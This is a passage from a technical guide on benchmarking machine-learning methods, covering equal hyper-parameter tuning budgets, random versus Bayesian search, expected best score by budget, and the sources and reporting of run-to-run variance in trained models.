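| Compute, if B takes a third as long per run | 24 | 72 |

Equal density gives B 216 trials and A only 24. Suppose the methods are equally good, with configuration scores that follow the same normal distribution and have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 24 draws is 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 216 is 2.77 above. B would therefore lead by about 1.6 points on average. B's winning configuration may be that good, but A would probably have found an equally good one with 216 trials.

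Giving both methods the same number of trials puts B at a disadvantage instead. Testing every combination of just two values for each of B's five hyper-parameters would take 32 runs, so the researcher has to hold at least one constant. The obvious candidates are the two that A lacks, but they may be what makes B different from A.

Giving each method equal compute comes closest to matching what users pay for. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) recommend this when models differ in size, with compute calculated as the number of trials times the average compute per trial. They used this approach to test whether, for the language model DeBERTaV3, it is better to tune the number of passes through the training data (between one and four) or leave it at the default of three. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that the default was better.

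### Why random search beats a grid

B's grid wastes much of its compute because its 216 runs try only four learning rates, 54 times each. If only the learning rate matters on this task, four runs would have given the same information. Random search draws a new value for every hyper-parameter in every run, so 24 runs try 24 different learning rates.

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued that typically only a few hyper-parameters matter on any one dataset, and that these differ between datasets, so nobody can design a small grid in advance that suits them all. They tested the idea on eight sets of small images, using a simple neural network with seven hyper-parameters. Random search with eight trials matched or beat the grids that an earlier study had used to tune such networks, which averaged about 100 trials.

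They then fitted a statistical model to the scores to see which hyper-parameters had made a difference. Between one and four did, depending on the dataset. The learning rate mattered on every dataset, while others, such as the number of hidden units, mattered only on some. A grid with four values for each of four hyper-parameters would already need 256 runs.

The chance that random search succeeds has a simple formula. If a share *v* of the search space holds good configurations, then the probability of hitting at least one of them in *T* trials is

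$$P=1-(1-v)^T$$

With *v* = 5%, a search of 24 trials succeeds 71% of the time, and one of 59 trials succeeds 95% of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of hyper-parameters, so B needs no more trials than A if its two extra hyper-parameters hardly affect the score. If they do matter, *v* is smaller and B needs more trials. Random search therefore reduces the penalty for having many hyper-parameters but doesn't remove it.

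A wider search space also requires more trials. When Bergstra and Bengio added image preprocessing options to the search, it took 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grids consistently. But with 64 or more trials, the wider space gave better models than the narrow one.

The benchmark also needs a rule for drawing hyper-parameter values. Drawing learning rates uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1 puts about 90% of them above 0.01, so the search hardly tests small ones. With a uniform draw on a logarithmic scale, a third of them fall in each factor of ten.

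### Quasi-random and Bayesian search

Random points form clumps and leave gaps. A quasi-random sequence, such as the Sobol sequence, spreads its points more evenly, both over the whole space and along each hyper-parameter. In simulations where the good region filled 1% of the space, Bergstra and Bengio found that a Sobol search hit it a few percentage points more often than a random search. The advantage was largest with 100 to 300 trials. A Sobol search takes no extra compute, so there is little reason to prefer random points.

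Bayesian search learns from the trials it has already run. It starts with a few random configurations and fits a model that predicts the score of any other configuration, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. It then picks the configuration with the largest expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y_\lambda-y^{*},\,0)\big]$$

Here λ is a configuration, *y* with the subscript λ is its unknown score, and *y*\* is the best score so far. A configuration can rank high because the model predicts a good score for it or because that prediction is very uncertain. The search trains the top-ranked configuration, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats. An early paper on this approach, *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* by Bergstra and others, found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, an older and harder-to-tune kind of network,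 and got significantly better results with model-based searches like this one.

Other algorithms save compute by stopping poor runs early. Hyperband, for instance, trains many configurations briefly, drops the worse ones and continues training the rest. In *HPOBench*, Eggensperger, Müller and colleagues (2021) compared 13 search algorithms and found that early stopping gave large speedups with a small compute budget but was less useful with a large one.

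Early stopping and Bayesian search are probably better than random search for tuning a single model, but they have drawbacks in a benchmark. Early stopping favors methods that improve quickly at first, and these may not finish best. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of language-model optimizers cross several times late in training, as the learning rate fell. Bayesian search is harder to run in parallel and to reproduce, because each trial depends on the ones before it. Random search also produces independent scores, so readers can work out what a smaller budget would have achieved.

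### Edges, spacing and near-ties

Even when both methods get the same number of trials, the choice of grid values can favor one of them. Suppose A works best with a learning rate of 0.01 and B with 0.03. The grid above includes A's best value, but the closest values for B are 0.01 and 0.1, each off by a factor of about three. An error of that size can matter. Wen and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate of Soap, an optimiser that treats weights as matrices, reduced its lead over Mars, and that small deviations from the best settings could reverse the ranking of two optimisers. The grid can also favor one method if the other's best value lies outside its range.

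A researcher can easily test the grid's spacing by adding values halfway between the best value and its neighbours. If the score rises by more than the noise between runs, the grid was too coarse. When learning rates are spaced by factors of two, the grid includes one within a factor of about 1.4 of each method's best rate, provided that rate lies inside the range.

The simplest way to check whether a search range is too narrow is to see whether the best value is the smallest or largest allowed, as Choi and colleagues did for their optimisers. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used a statistical version. They measured the share of trials with at least one hyper-parameter within 5% of an edge of its range, and compared that share between the best tenth of trials and all trials. If the ranges had been too narrow, the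 share would have been higher among the best trials. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points for the typical algorithm and 4.8 at most.

This test is rather insensitive for methods with many hyper-parameters. BCQ, one of the algorithms in the study, has eleven, and 85% of all its trials had at least one of them near an edge. Crowding in a single hyper-parameter could easily go unnoticed among the other ten, so testing each one separately would be better.

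The selection criterion should use validation data only, for the reasons given in the section on splits. But several configurations often have nearly the same validation score, and then which test score gets published is a matter of luck. Bergstra and Bengio instead averaged the test scores of all the configurations, weighting each by the probability that it was truly the best. Omi and colleagues averaged the best quarter of the trials, which in continuous control gave nearly the same ranking as retraining a single good configuration with five seeds.

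### The expected best score for a given budget

A researcher who has run 50 random trials can calculate what 5 or 20 trials would have been likely to find. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed doing this for every method in a comparison. Sort the *N* observed validation scores from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*_N. The best of *n* random draws is no higher than the *i*-th score only if all *n* draws are, which has a probability of (*i*/*N*)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

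$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^{*}]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

Suppose four trials of method A scored 70, 72, 75 and 80, and four trials of method B scored 74, 75, 76 and 77. For *n* = 1, every score has a weight of 1/4, so the formula gives the plain averages, 74.25 for A and 75.50 for B. For *n* = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the formula gives (70 + 216 + 375 + 560)/16 = 76.31 for A and 76.13 for B.

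B is better with a tuning budget of one trial, and A is better with two or more, so a claim that A is better than B is incomplete without the budget.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this formula gives values that are too low on average, because it can draw the same trial twice and the repeat cannot raise the best score. The corrected version averages the best score over all sets of *n* different trials. For *n* = 2, A has six possible pairs, whose best scores are 72, 75, 80, 75, 80 and 80, with an average of 77.00.

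| Trials | A, original formula | B, original formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.25 | 75.50 | 74.25 | 75.50 |
| 2 | 76.31 | 76.13 | 77.00 | 76.33 |
| 3 | 77.48 | 76.44 | 78.75 | 76.75 |
| 4 | 78.22 | 76.62 | 80.00 | 77.00 |

The bias can change a ranking. In one simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 observed trials, the original formula ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

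The corrected formula's estimate still depends on which trials the search happened to run. Lourie and colleagues took two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of classifiers. In one sample the second classifier eventually overtook the first, and in the other it never did. They developed confidence bands for the whole curve of best score against budget, which show when there are too few trials to tell which classifier is better. Running many more trials than the largest budget of interest also helps.

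Rankings do change with the tuning budget in practice. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on film reviews. Logistic regression had the better expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the network was better with more. They also compared three ways of feeding words into another classifier, measuring the budget in hours. A fixed list of word vectors, which needed the least compute, was best with less than two hours of tuning. Vectors from a frozen language model were best between about six hours and a day, and retraining the language model too was best with ten days.

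A ranking can also hold at every budget tested. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, ran about 400 random trials per method and dataset, always starting with the default configuration. They shuffled the order of the trials 15 times and plotted the test score of the best configuration found so far. Tree-based methods stayed ahead of the neural networks of the time throughout. This is much stronger evidence than a lead at one budget, because it counters the objection that the networks only needed more tuning.

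### JumpStart: 162,864 trained policies

Omi and colleagues studied offline policy learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded behavior alone. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half the datasets involve continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot arm, and the other half come from Atari games, where the program chooses from a short list of actions. Five of the algorithms ran on both halves and five on continuous control only. Most pairs of algorithm and dataset got 200 trials, with settings chosen by random search and a form of Bayesian search.

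The algorithms ranked differently after tuning. Omi and colleagues also ran several algorithms on 49 datasets with the inventors' code and recommended settings. BCQ was ahead of IQL in those runs, but after tuning IQL led on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. The tuned runs mostly used a different code library, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions, had often ranked near the bottom of earlier leaderboards. After tuning, it ranked in the middle in continuous control, and a version that learns only from the more successful recordings came first on Atari.

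Omi and colleagues then asked how many trials a comparison needs. They tracked the best score found so far and how closely the ranking of algorithms matched the ranking after all the trials. In continuous control, most of the gain in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. A researcher who stops when the scores level off may therefore have well-tuned policies but still rank the algorithms in the wrong order. This is plausible when the leading algorithms have similar scores, because small late gains can then change their order. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking was mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept rising.

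They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. For Atari, that seems ample if only the ranking of the algorithms matters. For continuous control, it's enough to give every algorithm a respectable score, but a close ranking could still change with more trials. The reference for comparison was the ranking after 200 trials, which might also have changed with more. Extra seeds can't make up for too few trials, since the choice of configuration affected scores more than the seed did in 92% of cases.

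Even after tuning, the choice of datasets could change which algorithm won. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures in 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets and 15% of those with 20. In some of the subsets with 10 to 12 datasets, ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ came clearly first. Published evaluations often use about that many datasets, so a researcher could pick a respectable-looking benchmark that favors almost any of the stronger algorithms.

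The source of the recordings also mattered. Rankings on data from humans, scripted controllers and trained programs agreed less with each other than rankings on random groups with the same numbers of datasets did. Some of the groups had only four to eight datasets, so the figures for any one source are rough.

### Optimisers for language models, tuned again

Few groups can afford even 25 full training runs of a language model. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, including the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay and the batch size. A grid search with three values for each setting would take 19,683 runs.

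Weak tuning has led to conflicting results. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) reports that the inventors of Lion found it better than AdamW, but the inventors of Sophia later found AdamW slightly better than Lion, and Sophia better than both. Inventors know their own method best and may tune it more successfully than the methods they compare it with.

Wen and colleagues (see the section on fairness) avoided the full grid by changing one hyper-parameter at a time. They started from settings close to those in each optimiser's original paper, tried every listed value of one hyper-parameter, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They did the same for each of the other hyper-parameters, then repeated the whole round until nothing improved. With eight hyper-parameters and four values each, one round takes about 25 runs, against 65,536 for the grid. The search stops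 when no single change improves the configuration enough, so it can miss a pair of changes that help only together.

They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then checked which hyper-parameters needed new values from one combination to the next. Muon needed a new value only for the learning rate, while AdamW needed new values for four hyper-parameters: the learning rate, warmup (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises), weight decay and batch size. They searched only these hyper-parameters in the larger settings.

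*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025), which put AdEMAMix and Mars ahead of Muon, differed from Wen's comparison in tuning as well as batch sizes. For larger models, Semenov's group reused learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller ones without tuning them for every optimiser. Wen's group searched again at a similar size and mostly found values of 0.004 to 0.008. It also tuned a separate learning rate for the parts of the network that Muon leaves to another optimiser, which improved Muon's results.

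It is still unclear how much the newer optimisers help at full scale. In Wen's results, their advantage shrank as models grew, and a curve fitted to those results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models at NVIDIA, with up to 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion are active at a time, and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW.

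These results are evidence against the extrapolated curve, but they don't establish how large the advantage is under equal tuning. Khona and colleagues used very large batches, up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's performance drops. They also matched the typical size of the weight updates across optimisers rather than searching for each optimiser's best learning rate at full scale. This is fairer than using the same learning rate, but one optimiser might still work better with larger updates than another.

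### When a full search costs too much

Omi and colleagues built default configurations from their own searches. For each algorithm, they pooled the best tenth of the trials from each training environment and used the median value of each numerical hyper-parameter. They tested these defaults on 25 environments not used to choose the values. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the existing defaults of a popular library, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults gave about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. The other half is large enough to change a ranking, so good defaults are better suited to a pilot study than to a final comparison.

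**Transfer from small models.** For models with 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues predicted the best value *h* of each sensitive hyper-parameter from smaller runs, using the formula

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other four letters are constants fitted to 12 smaller settings. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at the large size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. That is reassuring for AdamW, but they did not report the same check for Muon. If the prediction were worse for Muon, its advantage at that size would look smaller than it is.

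A shared search can leave a hyper-parameter fixed if it hardly affects the comparison. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned Muon's main learning rate for every model size and data budget, but set its second learning rate to the best value for AdamW. To check whether this was unfair to Muon, the study varied the second rate from half to 2.8 times that value in small models. The best loss changed by at most 0.021 nats, while Muon's lead over AdamW was between 0.03 and 0.20 nats. Such a check takes far fewer runs than tuning both rates everywhere, and a benchmark could require one for every hyper-parameter it leaves fixed.

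*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) tests two new versions of Muon using settings that published benchmarks had already tuned for Muon. Both beat Muon in the reported comparisons. Because the settings suit the older method, this kind of comparison tends to understate a new method's advantage. However, one version has an extra coefficient, and choosing its value gave that version a little tuning that Muon did not get. Reusing settings works only between closely related methods. AdamW's settings would be a poor starting point for Muon, whose best learning rate was more than five times AdamW's in most of the larger models in the study of fine-tuning.

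Self-tuning optimisers aim to need little or no search, for example by estimating a suitable step size from the gradients during training. A benchmark can treat such a method as having a search space with one configuration, provided that any trial runs it makes internally count toward its budget, as they do in one of AlgoPerf's two tracks. These methods should do best at a budget of one trial, which is also the budget that matters to someone who can train a large model only once.

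Grinsztajn and colleagues released the result of every trial in their searches, which took 20,000 hours of compute for each method. Anyone with a new method can run the same number of trials on the same datasets and compare the curves without rerunning the baselines. The old trials are valid only while the environment, splits and metric stay the same.

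## How much trained models vary, and how to estimate it

A tuned method does not have a single score. If a researcher repeats the whole experiment, the result changes, for several reasons:

- Data sample: which examples the method gets for training and validation.
- Initial weights.
- Data order: the order in which training visits the examples, and so which ones share a batch.
- Augmentation: random alterations of the training examples, such as flipping or cropping an image.
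- Dropout and other random operations inside the network.
- Hyper-parameter search: which configurations the search happens to try.
- Numerical noise: the rounding differences that remain when every seed is fixed.

All of these change the trained model. Test-sampling error is separate, because it affects even a model trained only once, and retraining on the same split does not remove it. If a model gets a share *a* of *n* test examples right, the standard error of that share is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), so a score of 84% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

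### Measuring one source at a time

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources separately on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in larger ones, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. The networks ranged from a shallow one for the protein task to BERT for the two language tasks.

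For each source of variation within training, they set the hyper-parameters to reasonable values, held all the other seeds fixed and trained with 200 different seeds for that source. They varied the data sample with the bootstrap, which draws a training set at random with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The examples left out (about 37% on average) can serve as the test set. To measure numerical noise, they also trained 200 times with every seed fixed.

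To measure the variation caused by the search, they fixed the other random choices and ran random search, Bayesian search and grid search 20 times each, independently, with up to 200 trials per search. Ordinary grid search isn't random, but someone has to choose the grid's values, so they shifted the ranges slightly from one grid search to the next.

The data sample caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The data order caused about as much as the initial weights, as did the hyperparameter searches on average. Researchers who repeated their runs usually changed only the initial weights, so they saw a small part of the total variation. The total was about as large as the typical gap between one published record and the next.

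Most of the variation from the data sample seems to come from small test sets, and less from what the networks learned from different training examples. Each bootstrap draw changes the test set as well as the training set, and on the three classification tasks the simple formula for test-sampling error predicted the observed spread quite well. The data sample would probably matter less on a benchmark with a very large test set.

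### Searching once or searching every time

The most faithful way to estimate a method's expected score is to repeat the whole procedure *k* times, each time drawing a new split, running a new search of *T* trials and training with new seeds. This takes about *k* × *T* training runs. Searching once and training the winning configuration *k* times takes only *k* + *T* runs. With *k* = 100 and *T* = 200, the first approach takes about 20,000 runs and the second takes 300.

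The cheaper average is less accurate because its runs have something in common. If the search happened to pick a poor configuration, all *k* scores are too low together. Let *V* be the variance of one run's score over complete repetitions of the experiment, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs that share a search. The variance of a sum of *k* scores contains *k* variances, each equal to *V*, and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ*V*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

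$$\operatorname{Var}[\bar{s}_k]=\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The formula has the same form as the one for repeated splits of a single dataset. Suppose *V* = 1 and ρ = 0.3. With 10 runs, the variance is 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37, so the standard error is 0.61. With 100 runs, the standard error is still 0.55. Independent runs would give standard errors of 0.32 and 0.10, so 100 runs that share one search estimate the mean about as precisely as three independent runs.

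Varying more sources helps because it lowers ρ. If every run uses the same split, every score includes the effect of that split. The table uses invented figures in which the split accounts for half of a total variance of 1, the search for 0.3 and the training seeds for 0.2. It treats these effects as additive, although real effects are not. The third column gives the standard error that a researcher would calculate from the spread of the 100 scores.

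| What changes between the 100 runs | ρ | Calculated standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Training seeds and split | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Training seeds, split and search | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Changing only the seeds between runs produces the smallest error bar but the least accurate average, because the scores are all off by the same unknown amount.

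Bouthillier and colleagues checked this on their tasks by repeating the single-search procedure 20 times and measuring how much the averages varied. When only the initial weights changed, 100 runs were at best as accurate as two complete repetitions. When only the data sample changed, 100 runs were as accurate as 2 to 10 complete repetitions, depending on the task. When everything except the search varied, they were as accurate as 2 to 100.

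In their experiments, 100 complete repetitions took 1,070 hours, 51 times as long as the 21 hours needed for one search followed by 100 runs. With the same number of runs, the average from a single search was nearly as accurate as the average from complete repetitions on some tasks, but far less accurate on others. Changing all the training seeds and the split takes no more training than changing only the initial weights, so there is little reason not to do it where the benchmark allows new splits.

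A compromise is to run *m* searches and divide the *k* runs equally among the winning settings, which gives a variance of ρ*V*/*m* + (1 − ρ)*V*/*k*. In the example with ρ = 0.3, five searches with 20 runs each give a standard error of 0.26, less than half of what one search gives. With 200 trials per search, this takes about 1,100 training runs.

### All configurations or only the winners

The finding that searches cause no more variation than initial weights is compatible with the result of Omi and colleagues, who found that the choice of configuration affected scores more than the seed did in 92% of cases. Omi and colleagues measured the spread across all the configurations that a search tried, good and bad, while Bouthillier and colleagues took only the best configuration from each search and measured how much the tuned result changes when the search is repeated.

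Suppose the scores of random configurations are spread evenly between 60 and 85, which gives a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The best of 50 such configurations scores 84.5 on average, and this best score has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points across repeated searches. The 7.2 points measure how much a researcher risks by not tuning, while the 0.5 points belong in the error bar of a tuned method.

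The variation between winners shrinks only if the search is large enough to find a good configuration reliably. With three trials instead of 50, the best score in this example would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

### Why the sources do not add up

Zhuang and colleagues found that removing one source of variation often has almost no effect. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each source. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points.

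| What changed between runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| Numerical noise on the GPU | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |

If the four effects were independent and additive, together they would give 0.47. Summers and Dinneen attribute the result to the instability of training. They trained two copies of the network that differed only in the last bit of one weight. After three passes through the data, the copies' accuracies were 10 points apart. They finished at 90.0% and 90.1%, but were still different networks. Any change to the weights, however small, is enough to produce nearly the full variation.

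*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, the study of lucky seeds, suggests why the final spread is so similar whatever the cause. Fully trained networks get about the same share of new images right but differ in which ones. Each test image then behaves like a biased coin, which a new training run tosses again. If ε_i is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong, the tosses alone give the test score a variance of

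$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Subtracting this amount from the observed variance estimates how much the networks really differ in quality. (An exact version multiplies the result by *n*/(*n* − 1), which makes little difference for a large test set.) On CIFAR-10, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the coin tosses alone would give 0.145. The real differences in accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

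Training variance on a fixed test set and test-sampling error overlap. Both include chance variation in how well a particular model does on particular examples, so adding them would count that variation twice. A larger test set reduces this shared part.

The same calculation shows where runs do differ in quality. The study fine-tuned two sizes of one language model, BERT-base and BERT-large, 1,000 times each, continuing their training on a small dataset for recognising paraphrases.

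| Training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Training runs produce models that truly differ in quality when training is too short or when fine-tuning sometimes fails. True accuracy can also vary more between runs on a different type of test data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, its estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Designers of a benchmark that tests methods on unfamiliar data should therefore expect more variation between runs, which a larger test set will not remove.

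*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) trained the same image generator with 25 seeds and produced ten sets of images with each trained network. Each set was scored by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. The average FID was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across retrained networks and 0.14 across sets of images from the same network. Papers on image generation that report an error bar usually base it on new images from one network, which leaves out the larger variation from retraining.

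The largest source of variation was the random noise that this kind of generator adds to its training images at every step, a source that classifiers do not have. Varying the noise alone gave a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the initial weights and 0.22 for the data order. These effects also overlap, since independent effects would have combined to give a standard deviation of 0.50.

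Numerical noise hardly mattered, unlike in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. With all seeds fixed, 24 runs ended with weights that differed by 5 to 6%, but the FID had a standard deviation of only 0.05. The results may differ because accuracy on a fixed test set changes whenever individual answers change, even if the network is no better or worse, whereas FID depends on the overall statistics of 50,000 images. The effect of a source of variation therefore has to be measured for each kind of model and metric.

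### Language models

Repeated fine-tuning of the same large language model can give surprisingly different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their initial adapter weights and data order scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. The study estimates the test-sampling error of a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. Its written conclusions had relied on differences between single runs, none larger than the 7.7-point range of these three, and repeating one experiment overturned five of those conclusions.

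The poor run did much worse on logic questions and left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 3% and 10% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Other measurements of the same three models were stable, as all of them reasoned in Greek and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The same set of models can therefore be too noisy to compare on one metric but not on another.

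Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of how much scores vary. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. If scores are normally distributed, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate after ten runs, and about 0.8 to 1.5 times after 20.

Training a language model from scratch (pretraining) is usually more stable, but not always. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) started from a public set of models with one training run at each size. It added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with new initial weights and new batches. Average accuracy on common benchmarks was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with sudden jumps in their loss during training. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, so a researcher who trained one model of that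 size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

Models trained with different seeds can have similar accuracy but give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training, which is consistent with networks making different mistakes at the same rate.

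Small benchmark gains are hard to establish with models that university groups can afford to train. According to *Physics of Language Models*, accuracy can swing by 2 to 4% between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, so a 2% improvement is often just noise. The loss can be steadier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* fitted a curve to the losses of four model sizes to predict the loss of an infinitely large model. The prediction of 3.43 varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

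The variation between runs can depend heavily on the setting, even for the same technique. Pre-pretraining, for example, trains a model on artificial strings, such as nested brackets, before training it on ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran identical setups three times on several languages, mostly with models of 154 million weights. In some setups, the technique saved training text in one run and wasted it in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated its most important comparison with three seeds at 3 billion weights and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Any one of these runs would have given nearly the right answer, whereas a single run in the first study could have supported either conclusion, and only repeated runs could reveal this difference.

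When a model is trained in several stages, repeating only the last stage, which usually takes the least compute, leaves out any variation from the earlier ones. For example, *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) builds a language model for speech on top of a separately trained encoder, which turns sound into discrete units. New seeds for the language model alone would miss any variation that comes from training the encoder. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) reports the stages separately, with three fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model and then three complete pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once. Readers who plan to download the pretrained model can use the first error bar, and those who plan to train a new one can use the second.

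The variation can also change which method ranks first. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined 34 metrics for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. The study trained several variants with three seeds each, and only nine of the metrics ranked the same variant first for all three seeds.

### When only one run is affordable

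A researcher who can train a large model only once can roughly estimate the noise from that run's checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures checkpoint noise on a benchmark as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by their average. To test whether this can substitute for repeated training, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion weights, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Scores also varied more between runs on benchmarks with noisier checkpoints. Checkpoint noise explained 82% of the differences between benchmarks in the noise from initial weights, and 86% of those in the noise from data order.

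If the variation between checkpoints correlates highly with the variation between runs, it shows which benchmarks are noisy, but the two can still differ in size. In the pre-pretraining study with 3 billion weights, the three baseline runs scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of 0.25 points, while the checkpoints of that configuration had a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio probably also depends on the learning rate, since checkpoints hardly differ once the steps are very small. All the checkpoints of a run share its history, so they can't show whether the whole run is an outlier.

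Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging scores over several checkpoints made small models better at predicting the results of large ones. This requires extra evaluation but no extra training.

For a two-class classifier, the variance between runs can also be estimated from a single run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* derives that, if runs do not differ in true quality, the variance of their test error is about the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. An error rate of 10% on 1,000 examples therefore implies a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between runs. The formula fitted very well on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. It gives a minimum, because any real differences in quality between runs add to the variance.

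Researchers can also repeat small versions of the experiment. Dufour and colleagues found that the standard deviation of FID between seeds stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of the average across four generator sizes and most of training. If that holds for other models, a researcher could measure the relative variation on a small model and apply it to a large one. But this may be unreliable, because the outliers in PolyPythias occurred only at the largest size.

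If there is enough compute for a few extra runs, it makes sense to use them to repeat the comparison that matters most, as the study with 3 billion weights did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends doing this before the other experiments. Its own repeat came after weeks of work on differences that turned out to be smaller than the noise.

### Searching for a lucky seed

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, named after the PyTorch command that sets the seed, showed how much accuracy can be gained by searching for a good seed. Picard trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. At the time, a gain of 1.82 points, the gap between the worst and best seeds, could get a paper into a leading conference.

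The best seed was 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve would be about 3.9 above on average, so there is no sign that any seed was special. With training twice as long, 500 runs still differed by up to 1.3 points. On ImageNet, with 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks, the best and worst runs were about half a point apart.

Few researchers deliberately try thousands of seeds, but Picard was concerned that they do something similar without noticing. Each time they change a detail of their method and train again, they also get new random choices, and they keep the version that scores best. Suppose 20 such changes have no effect and the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points. The best of the 20 versions will still beat the average by about 0.37 points. Training the final version again with new seeds removes this advantage, provided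 the researcher reports the new scores and not the old one.

The lucky seeds in Picard's experiment probably did better mainly on that test set, given what later work found about CIFAR-10. With image generators, a lucky run can produce a model that really is better. For the largest generator that Dufour and colleagues trained, the luckiest run reached the unluckiest run's final FID in half as many steps. A researcher who got that lucky run while testing a new training method would be wrong to credit the method with doubling the training speed.

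### What to report

Benchmarks should report at least the score of every run. Ten scores fit on one line and show whether the results scatter evenly or include one failure, as the Greek fine-tuning did. Reporting only its average of 73.8 and standard deviation of 4.4 would have hidden that two of the three models scored above 76.

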